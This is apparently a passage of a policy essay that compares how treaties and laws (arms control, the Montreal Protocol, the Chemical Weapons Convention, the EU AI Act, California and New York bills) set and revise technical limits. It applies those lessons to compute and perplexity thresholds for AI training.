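All 53 governments had the same scientific report, and the convention's test is mainly medical, so a split along these lines suggests that other considerations mattered. The split does not show that the winning side followed the science, because several governments that voted yes had already legalised medical cannabis and had their own reasons to welcome the advice. The United States supported this recommendation while opposing others in the same package, according to Marijuana Moment's *United Nations Removes Marijuana From Most Strict Global Drug Category* (2020). Governments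 with few doctors or police might also have sincerely expected more harm from looser controls than richer governments did.

The decision had less effect than one might expect from the argument over it. Cannabis had been in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, as UNODC's *CND Votes on Recommendations for Cannabis and Cannabis-Related Substances* (2020) explains. The decision removed it from Schedule IV but left it in Schedule I, which carries the convention's standard controls.

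### Which safeguards have worked?

Published reasons would let outsiders compare a ruling with the facts, but the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations barred publication of its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Two men who had helped run the commission defended this privacy. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that confidentiality had contributed substantially to the commission's success. Graybeal added that it let the two sides clear up ambiguous events before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing.

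An episode in 1978 suggests that the commission could have survived more openness. The American government published a paper on compliance with the SALT I agreements in February, and Soviet officials objected the next month, but they still signed the definition of testing in an ABM mode in November. Graybeal preferred to keep discussions private while they lasted and then consider releasing the results, which seems a better rule than blanket secrecy. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 1978 definition was still classified in April 2000, so for more than twenty years the public could not read the official meaning of a central phrase in a public treaty.

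A separate scientific panel makes it obvious when governments overrule the experts. The WHO's advice probably mattered in the cannabis case, because the commission could not have made the change without that advice and approved it very narrowly. But governments were free to reject the WHO's other cannabis proposals, and they did so. The 1971 drug convention goes further by making the WHO's assessments decisive on medical and scientific matters, but it also lets the commission weigh economic, social and legal factors. A government can therefore still reject the advice on one of those other grounds.

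Deadlines have a mixed record. The drug commission could postpone its vote, and nearly two years passed between the WHO's recommendation and the vote. The Joint Commission had a firm date, which gave its members a reason to grant exemptions. A deadline is safer when the members gain nothing by granting approval by the due date.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, if Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspicious site, the commission had seven days to settle the matter, with five of its eight votes needed for a decision. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together held exactly five. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four needed a vote from Iran, Russia or China to reach five. The rule depended on a particular bloc staying together, and there is no public record of the commission ever using it.

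The best evidence is for a stated default, a rule for what happens if the members cannot agree. The ABM Treaty allowed new test ranges only if they were "agreed", and in 1975 a new Soviet radar on the Kamchatka peninsula started an argument about whether the site was an agreed range. The 1978 statement listed the existing ranges, including Kamchatka, and required a country building a new one to notify the other side within 30 days of starting construction. After any necessary clarification, the range would count as agreed, so neither government could block it by refusing to answer.

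The UN resolution that endorsed the Iran deal had a stronger default. If a participating state reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single veto was enough to restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid, as most council members had done in 2020 when the United States tried to use the procedure after leaving the deal. The default prevented deadlock over restoring sanctions, but states argued instead about who was entitled to start the process.

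### The United States and China judging their own laboratories

A body led by the United States and China would most resemble the Standing Consultative Commission, in which two rivals each held a veto and judged the other's secret projects. The SA-5 radar could keep tracking missiles while the commissioners talked, so the United States gained nothing by refusing to settle. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, however, one inspector's refusal would hold up a large training run in the other country, so a government could demand something in return for its consent.

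Suppose two countries each submit ten runs a year, and three of each country's runs are dangerous. Honest inspectors who could identify the dangerous runs would approve 14 in total. Two hostile governments might approve none. Two governments that traded approvals would approve all 20, including the six dangerous ones, and the commission would seem to the public to be working well. The Iran exemptions suggest how easily this could happen if both governments wanted good news before a summit. Outsiders could look for approvals that came in pairs, or in the same week as a trade agreement. Graybeal thought it was a mistake to link the settlement of one compliance question to another, but a treaty could hardly stop two presidents from doing so in private.

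Secrecy would probably be a bigger problem than it was for Iran or for cannabis. Laboratories would want to protect their methods, and governments their spies. Graybeal thought one of the best deterrents to cheating was Soviet uncertainty about what American intelligence could detect. If an American inspector knew from an intercepted message that a Chinese laboratory had hidden part of its plan, the inspector might refuse the run without saying why. Chinese officials could not tell that refusal from an attempt to hold back a competitor.

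Bloc voting would hardly matter on a council of two members but could emerge if the council grew. When three other former Soviet republics joined Russia in the ABM talks in the 1990s, critics in Congress feared a 4–1 vote against American proposals. Clinton administration officials replied that the three republics had their own interests, and the head of the arms control agency testified that the three had not complicated the negotiations.

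The two inspectors would face domestic pressure in different ways. American companies could lobby Congress, which in 1995 helped push the administration back to its earlier position on missile speeds. In China, the leadership that instructs the inspector also wants the country's laboratories to succeed.

If the inspectors were also the technical experts, there would be no independent advice for anyone to overrule. A panel that included scientists from other countries could give a written opinion on each run before the inspectors decided. It could assess some plans without knowing which country had sent them. It could also occasionally reassess an old plan under the other country's name, to test directly whether the country affected the result. Disguising the plans would be difficult, since the type of chip or the language of the training data would often reveal the country.

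## How are technical limits changed without a new treaty or law?

Any numerical limit in an AI agreement will go out of date, so the drafters have to decide who may change it and how much say each government gets. MIRI's drafts let a council change the limits and include a thirty-day emergency power. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt a decision that binds all of them to tighter limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can add a chemical to its lists if no government objects. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments block the change. In California, officials can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature.

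| | Montreal Protocol: adjustment | Chemical Weapons Convention: change to the lists | EU AI Act: threshold | California's SB 53: definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes** | Any party | Any party | The European Commission | The state's Department of Technology |
| **Who advises** | Panels of experts | The organisation's director-general and its Executive Council | Experts from the member states | Academics, companies and other governments |
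| **Who decides** | The parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | The parties, by silence, or by a conference vote if one objects | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature and the governor |
| **Those who object and lose** | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| **Usual minimum time** | A year from the proposal | About a year from the proposal | Three months after adoption | About a year from the recommendation |
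| **Outside the power** | New substances | The definition of a chemical weapon | The duties of developers above the threshold | Any change without a new law |

### Tightening a limit for every country at once

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume, usually as a percentage of its level in a base year. To combine several chemicals in one figure, a country multiplies the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, which is listed in an annex, and adds the results. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties change the percentages, the dates and the ozone-depleting potentials by a procedure called adjustment.

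At least every four years, panels of experts first review the science, the available substitutes and the costs. A government then sends its proposal to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, which must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus before they vote. Their decision normally takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies them of it. On 7 December 1995, for example, they adopted tighter controls on several groups of chemicals. These applied to every party from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), and no country had to ratify them.

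A government that opposed an adjustment must comply with it or leave the treaty, which requires a year's notice. Countries accepted this loss of control under a voting rule that protects large groups. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change together. A 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. If all 198 parties voted today, and roughly 150 were developing countries, a change would need 132 votes, but 24 of the other 48 countries could still block it.

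In practice, the parties have always reached consensus. In July 2026, an extraordinary meeting settled a dispute over committee seats without a vote, which would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise over the years, but governments may also avoid proposals that would need one.

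The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Parties can also use an adjustment to loosen a control slightly. In 2018 they extended an allowance for HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, to fire-protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and a treatment for burns. The allowance is 0.5% of a country's baseline and lasts until 2030.

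Parties need an amendment, not an adjustment, to control a chemical that is not on the lists, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, in October 2016. It took effect in 2019, and by July 2026, 173 countries had ratified it and 25 had not. Trade rules can put pressure on countries that stay out. For example, the 1987 agreement required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990.

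Getting a new substance onto the agenda can be difficult too. At the July 2026 meeting, Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, but not for a limit on it. Lesotho called the gas the last ozone-depleting substance the Protocol does not control. Bahrain and several other countries objected that farming depends on it and that they were busy with existing commitments. Russia denied any connection between the gas and atmospheric ozone. Lesotho withdrew the proposal to consult further within the African Group.

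In an AI treaty with the same division between adjustments and amendments, the parties could lower a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP by adjustment. If the treaty's annex gave distillation a weight, as the Protocol does for each chemical, they could also adjust how the treaty counts a student model. But adding a cap on inference would need an amendment, and a country whose companies relied on inference scaling could refuse to ratify it. Drafters would therefore gain a lot by listing inference in the first version, even with a limit too high to affect anyone, because the parties could later lower that limit by adjustment.

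At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a limit would also become three times looser in the year before a correction took effect. The Protocol reduces this problem for chemicals by setting future cuts in advance. Most industrialised countries had to cut HFC consumption to 90% of their baseline in 2019 and 60% in 2024, and must reach 15% by 2036.

### Methyl bromide and the uses that survived a limit of zero

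Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to cut its production and consumption to 75% of the 1991 level in 1999, 50% in 2001, 30% in 2003 and zero in 2005. It allowed an exception to the zero limit for "critical uses", which the parties would define and approve themselves.

In 1997 the parties agreed on two conditions for an exemption, which the US Environmental Protection Agency quotes in *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The country asking for the exemption must determine that the lack of methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Both conditions leave plenty to judgment. For example, a farmer might call another pesticide economically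 infeasible because it is twice the price. The applicant's own government makes the first assessment.

A government collects applications from farmers, decides which to support and nominates an amount for each use. A technical committee of the Protocol evaluates the nominations, and then the parties approve an amount for a particular year. In the United States, each round took up to three years, and farmers who wanted methyl bromide in 2015 had to apply by August 2012.

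The first rounds were contentious enough to need extra meetings. Representatives of 114 governments met in Montreal in March 2004 and settled both nominations and the technical committee's working procedures, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Another extraordinary meeting followed in July 2005 because the regular one in Prague had left nominations for 2006 unresolved. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that it was short only because delegates had already spent several days in informal talks.

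EPA's figures show how much the United States requested and received as a percentage of its baseline:

| Year | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The limit fell to zero in 2005, the first year of the intended phase-out, but the amount approved for that year was higher than the 30% limit of the two previous years. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the limit applied to production and consumption as the treaty defines them, while users could meet part of an approved amount from existing stocks. Still, the zero limit would probably have made little difference to an American strawberry grower.

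The exemptions then shrank every year. The parties approved about 91% of the total amount the United States requested for 2005 to 2013, so most of the decline came from smaller requests. American officials may have asked for less because they expected scrutiny, or because farmers had found substitutes. Each exemption covered a stated amount for one year, and a government that wanted more had to make its case again.

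By 2025 very little was left. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* permits Canada 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2025 for growing strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to farms. Canada had to subtract any available stocks from that amount, and it committed not to apply for 2026. The Ozone Secretariat announced that in November 2026 the parties cut the methyl bromide committee's reporting to once every two years, unless the parties have specific needs.

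The Protocol handles another use of methyl bromide by a fixed rule. Its drafters defined the limits to exclude amounts used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment. This exemption has no maximum or expiry date, and no government has to justify it to the others. It remains in place, while the exemption that depended on judgment dwindled.

MIRI's drafts could use the same conditions for exemptions. A company training a driving model that needs 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would get permission for that amount, for a named run in a particular year, if it showed that it could not adapt an existing model. But generous early exemptions would be more dangerous for AI, where the harm might be irreversible, than they are for ozone. An extra tonne of methyl bromide adds a little to a global problem that governments can correct by cutting more later.

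### What the Novichok agents revealed about a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a ban based on purpose with lists of chemicals. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals invented after governments signed the treaty.

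An annex sorts certain chemicals into three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must declare the facilities that make them, except laboratories making very small amounts.

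On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. The British government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War, and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had described the agents publicly in the 1990s, but none was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time of the attack.

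The attack was illegal even though the Novichok agent was not on Schedule 1. Poisoning people is not a permitted purpose, so the general purpose criterion already banned using the agent or keeping a stock of it for such use. But because the agent was unlisted, a laboratory that made it did not have to declare it under the Schedule 1 rules, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it. To prove a violation before an attack, another government would have had to show what the laboratory intended. Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, an undeclared stock above the permitted trace amounts can be a violation whatever its owner says it is for.

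Any party can propose a change to the schedules. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, has 60 days to assess the consequences. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the organisation's Executive Council of 41 states recommends for or against it. If the council recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, it counts as approved. The change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. An uncontested change takes about a year.

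If one party objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all parties, where it needs a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An objector can therefore delay a change but not veto it. This procedure covers all changes to the schedules, as well as administrative and technical changes elsewhere in the annexes. It does not cover the definition of a chemical weapon in the main text, which governments can amend only at a special conference where a single vote against defeats the proposal.

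Novichok chemicals were added by the longer route. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them, and the council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected within the 90 days. In November 2019 the conference adopted the three countries' proposal and a revised version of Russia's on the same day, both by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty entered into force.

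Without Russia's objection, the first proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, so the objection caused a delay of about eight months. It also kept both proposals open until the parties could settle them together. The process took 27 months from the attack to the new rules, but the general purpose criterion applied throughout.

Listing whole families of chemicals also made the change harder to evade. If the parties had named only the chemical used in Salisbury, a chemist could have altered its structure slightly and produced an unlisted relative. An AI treaty with a list of restricted training methods would face the same choice between listing one algorithm and listing a class of them. A broad class would be harder to evade but would also restrict more harmless research.

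Miotti's 2023 treaty is structured much like the Convention, since it prohibits highly dangerous AI regardless of compute and also sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. But a purpose-based ban would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. A state has few innocent reasons to keep tonnes of a nerve agent, so inspectors can infer a lot about a chemical's purpose from its type and quantity. They could infer much less from the size of an AI model, because a company might train the same general-purpose model to write software, design drugs or attack computer networks.

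### The EU threshold as a presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including testing, security and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model poses such risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides cases that do not fit the presumption.

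A developer that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. The developer can request a reassessment six months after the decision, but only for new reasons.

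These powers address two of the problems with a fixed limit. A small student model that performed as well as its teacher could come under the stricter rules without any change to the limit. The driving model from the earlier example would stay outside those rules because the Act's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models. Similarly, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

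The Commission changes the number itself through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under authority the legislature gave it in the original law. It consults experts from the member states, then adopts the new figure. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can add another three. To block the act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, usually 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither blocks it, the change also binds governments that opposed it. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's authority.

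The Commission can use this power to update the threshold, but it cannot alter the basic duties that follow from crossing it. The Act also has no formula for deciding when the threshold is out of date, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes. He described the threshold in April 2026 as a static 10^25 FLOP, while the compute used for frontier training had been doubling about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months:

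6 months × log2(10) ≈ 20 months

Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The effect would depend heavily on timing. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26, so the higher threshold would have covered no known models then. The power to designate individual models makes a higher threshold less risky, because officials can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. But they have to find it first, and Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers to report their own compute figures.

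The EU might raise its threshold to avoid burdening ordinary models as large training runs become common, whereas MIRI's limits mostly need to be lowered. EU officials could use a delegated act to raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether they wanted it to track the frontier or a fixed level of danger.

### What counts toward 10^25 FLOP?

Revising the counting rules can change which projects are covered, even if the threshold stays the same. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and its preamble includes compute used for work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" (quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data all count, but the compute customers use after release does not.

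A harder question is who becomes responsible when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines answer it with a fraction. If the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the company that made it generally counts as the provider of a new model. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the opening example, the boundary is:

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

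The laboratory that retrained the model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP used about 14% of the original compute, so it would not become the provider. That share is also just below the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the boundary at a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and otherwise at a third of 10^23, the level at which they generally treat a model as general-purpose. Under the second figure, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the laboratory's run would be 27 times over the boundary. The same project could thus make the laboratory a provider or not, depending on what the first developer had published, a weakness shared by SALT II's 5% rule for missiles.

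A limit set as a fraction can also miss gradual changes. Suppose four companies improve a model in turn, each adding 32% to the total compute of the version it receives. If each measures its work against that version, none crosses the one-third boundary, but the last model's total compute is about three times the original's (1.32^4 ≈ 3.04).

The Commission adopted the one-third rule through guidelines, which don't require a delegated act because they only explain how it reads the law. It can revise them just as easily, so this is the fastest way to change how borderline projects are treated. However, guidelines have weaker legal force because they do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. If treaty negotiators gave a technical body power over the counting rules but not over the limit, that body would still have considerable control over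 the limit's effect.

### A yearly recommendation in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions.

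The department has to consider thresholds used elsewhere and input from academics, companies and others. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds fit these criteria better than capability tests do. But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it, and an ordinary California law takes effect the following January. A recommendation made at the start of 2027 would therefore usually change the law in 2028 at the earliest.

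An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold itself from January 2027, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead leaves the threshold to elected politicians, which delays any change by at least a year, and they may ignore the advice.

The two bills also treat modified models differently. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, and adds 4 × 10^25. Under the EU's one-third rule, the company would become the provider of a new model, because it added more than a third of the original compute (3.3 × 10^25). SB 1047 would also have covered the modified model separately if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, since the company used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 counts the original training and later modifications together, so the modified model is a frontier model.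 However, the law places duties only on developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so the company would have none.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally included an explicit clause on distillation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The June text is therefore an example of how to draft such a clause, but can't be relied on for what New York law now requires.

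At the price implied by the bill's figures, $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight-billion-parameter student in the earlier example used 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, worth about $48,000, so the clause would not have covered it even if its teacher had been a frontier model. A large company that distilled its best system into a cheaper product could have spent $5 million doing so. New York's clause would have covered that product at a twentieth of the compute that SB 53 requires, and no official would have had to decide whether it was as capable as its teacher.

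## Can the limit be tied to something other than a fixed amount of compute?

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and two papers from 2024 disagreed about how much this matters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter. They argued that it is easy to measure and correlates with risk, and that a high threshold leaves small developers alone because large runs are expensive. They wanted tests of the model, rather than the amount of compute, to determine which precautions a developer must take.

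Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She thought the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changed too quickly, to support a fixed number. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from the year before. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. If governments insisted on using compute, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

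Most later proposals either let the compute limit change or measure something other than compute. The table compares them by whether they track risk, whether rival governments could verify them, whether a developer can know the result before training, and who still has to exercise judgment.

| Limit based on | Follows risk? | Rivals can verify? | Known before training? | Who still judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
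| Fixed compute | Less each year | Yes, with agreed counting rules | Yes | Whoever revises the number |
| Compute on a schedule | Only with regular cuts | Harder if earlier models count | Yes | A board of experts |
| Distance from the largest run | No, it follows the leader | Only if the leader's total is known | Until somebody trains a larger model | Whoever certifies the largest run |
| Perplexity | Partly | With access to the model and a common test | Roughly | Whoever sets the limit and decides when to lift it |
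| Tests of capability | More directly | With access to the model | No | An agency or commission |
| A waiting period | Slows progress, whatever the danger | Only from inside the laboratory | Yes | Whoever decides which work is forbidden |
| Company size | Weakly | From accounts, for commercial companies | Yes | Auditors, mostly |

### A limit that rises every day

Drafters can keep counting compute and write future changes into the text, as the Montreal Protocol did for HFCs. One proposed international rule has two thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors watch the run, use a fixed share of its compute for tests and can pause it. No run may cross the upper one without special permission. Both thresholds rise slightly every day, to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that occurs when a pause ends and every laboratory starts a much larger run at once. If a discovery makes training more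 efficient, a neutral international board of experts can quickly vote to lower the thresholds.

Suppose the upper threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and rises by 0.1% a day, or 44% a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit loosens much faster than the schedule suggests:

| Years after the start | Limit in FLOP | FLOP needed for the same capability at the start |
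|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |

To keep capability constant, the threshold would have to fall by about 0.3% a day. The board could correct the schedule, but its power to cut the limit depends on discoveries. It would probably recognise another advance like the transformer, and after a sevenfold cut the daily rise would take more than five years to restore the old limit. When improvement comes steadily from better data and small engineering changes, there is no obvious time to vote on a cut. Because the rise is automatic and a cut needs a majority, the limit would keep rising every day while the board was deadlocked.

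The same design has a much stricter counting rule than MIRI's drafts. A developer must add up all the computing in a model's history since before September 2021, including the training of any model it started from and of any model that may have written some of its data. The eight-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would count as:

4.8 × 10^22 + 1.4 × 10^23 + 6.3 × 10^24 ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP

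That is 135 times what clearly counts under the November draft, and well over a limit of 10^24. The rule closes the gaps for distillation and successive fine-tuning runs, but it also applies to a university that wants to improve a published model's Portuguese.

Ordinary web text is harder to trace, because much of what people have posted since 2022 came from chatbots and a developer that collects it can't know which models wrote which pages. Under the design's safe harbour, a developer need not trace any further if it starts from random parameters and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021. A developer that wanted legal certainty would therefore train on text that is now more than five years old. Inspectors could check old text against dated archives, but for newer data they would have to judge how thoroughly a developer had to search for its origins.

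The board also decides on exceptions. A run may cross the upper threshold if a supermajority of the experts finds its safety case convincing and every government agrees. The schedule determines what happens in a normal year, and the board decides the rest.

### What if nobody may beat the largest run?

A threshold can also move with the field, for instance by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover. It projects 103 to 306 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with more crossing each threshold every year. Under the relative threshold, the median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

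Covering a steady number of models suits an agency with a fixed staff. But whether a model is covered then has little to do with danger, because it stops being covered once somebody else trains a much larger one, even though its own abilities haven't changed. A leading company could also free its competitors, or its own older products, from coverage by completing one enormous run. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run and a developer raised the record from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump from 10^26 to 10^27.

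The definition stops working under a treaty that caps training. Suppose the largest run before the treaty used 10^27 FLOP and the treaty then bans anything above 10^24. The relative threshold stays at 10^26, and no legal run comes near it. If the drafters counted only runs from the past year, the threshold would settle at 10^23. But as computing got cheaper, more and more laboratories would train models between 10^23 and the cap, so the agency would lose the steady caseload that was the definition's main attraction.

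Using a relative figure for the ban itself would be worse. If no run could exceed half of the previous year's largest, the limit would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years. If runs could be twice as large as the previous year's record, it would rise a thousandfold. Either way, the drafters would have set a schedule without basing its rate on evidence about risk.

A relative limit also depends on the size of the leader's largest run, which may be known only to the leader. A government could understate its laboratory's largest run to keep the threshold low for rivals, or overstate it to escape supervision. A treaty can avoid some of this misreporting by measuring against a fixed reference, such as the best model in existence on the day of signing. It would then have to define "best", which leads to measures of capability.

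### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on how well their models predict text, which is measured by perplexity. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, argues that new abilities come mostly from better prediction during pre-training, the first large training run, and that later training draws them out. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people and named perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for them.

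Perplexity can be worked out by hand for a short text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose that the four tokens that actually followed had received probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric average:

(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(−1/4) = 0.01^(−1/4) ≈ 3.16

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which here is about 1.15. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction.

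On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. The first limit would hold until researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no figure for the first limit and no date.

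Unlike a compute limit, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as methods improved, because a better algorithm lowers the score even if training compute stays the same. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can also estimate the score in advance. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final score from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but no one could predict which abilities would come with that score.

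Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture progress made after pre-training. Reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's results but leaves its perplexity unchanged. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do far more. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have permitted GPT-5.2. Perplexity would also miss the effect of running the old model with ten thousand times the usual computing, just as a FLOP count would.

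Comparing laboratories is difficult too, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, and the logarithmic penalties for all their tokens add up to 200. One model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200:

200 ÷ 250 = 0.8 per token

200 ÷ 200 = 1.0 per token

Under a limit of 0.9, the first model would be illegal and the second legal. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text itself and gives 0.29 for both models. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because the model uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data.

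That test data is OpenAI's internal code. A Chinese inspector is unlikely to get a copy, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that outsiders can't verify the scores. A treaty body would need its own secret collection of text, and would have to keep replacing it so that no model had seen it during training. The collection would also have to be large, because the step from 0.76 to 0.70 lowers perplexity itself by only 6%, and a small error could decide whether a model was legal.

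A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to do badly on the test. A developer could leave most computer code out of pre-training, so that the model predicts the test code poorly, and teach it programming afterwards. The developer could also stop pre-training just short of the limit and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. A cruder method is to make the model's stated probabilities less confident, which worsens its score without removing any ability. Inspectors with access to the parameters could detect and undo that change. They would need the full training history and further tests to catch the other two methods, which is presumably why OpenAI wants perplexity used with other evaluations.

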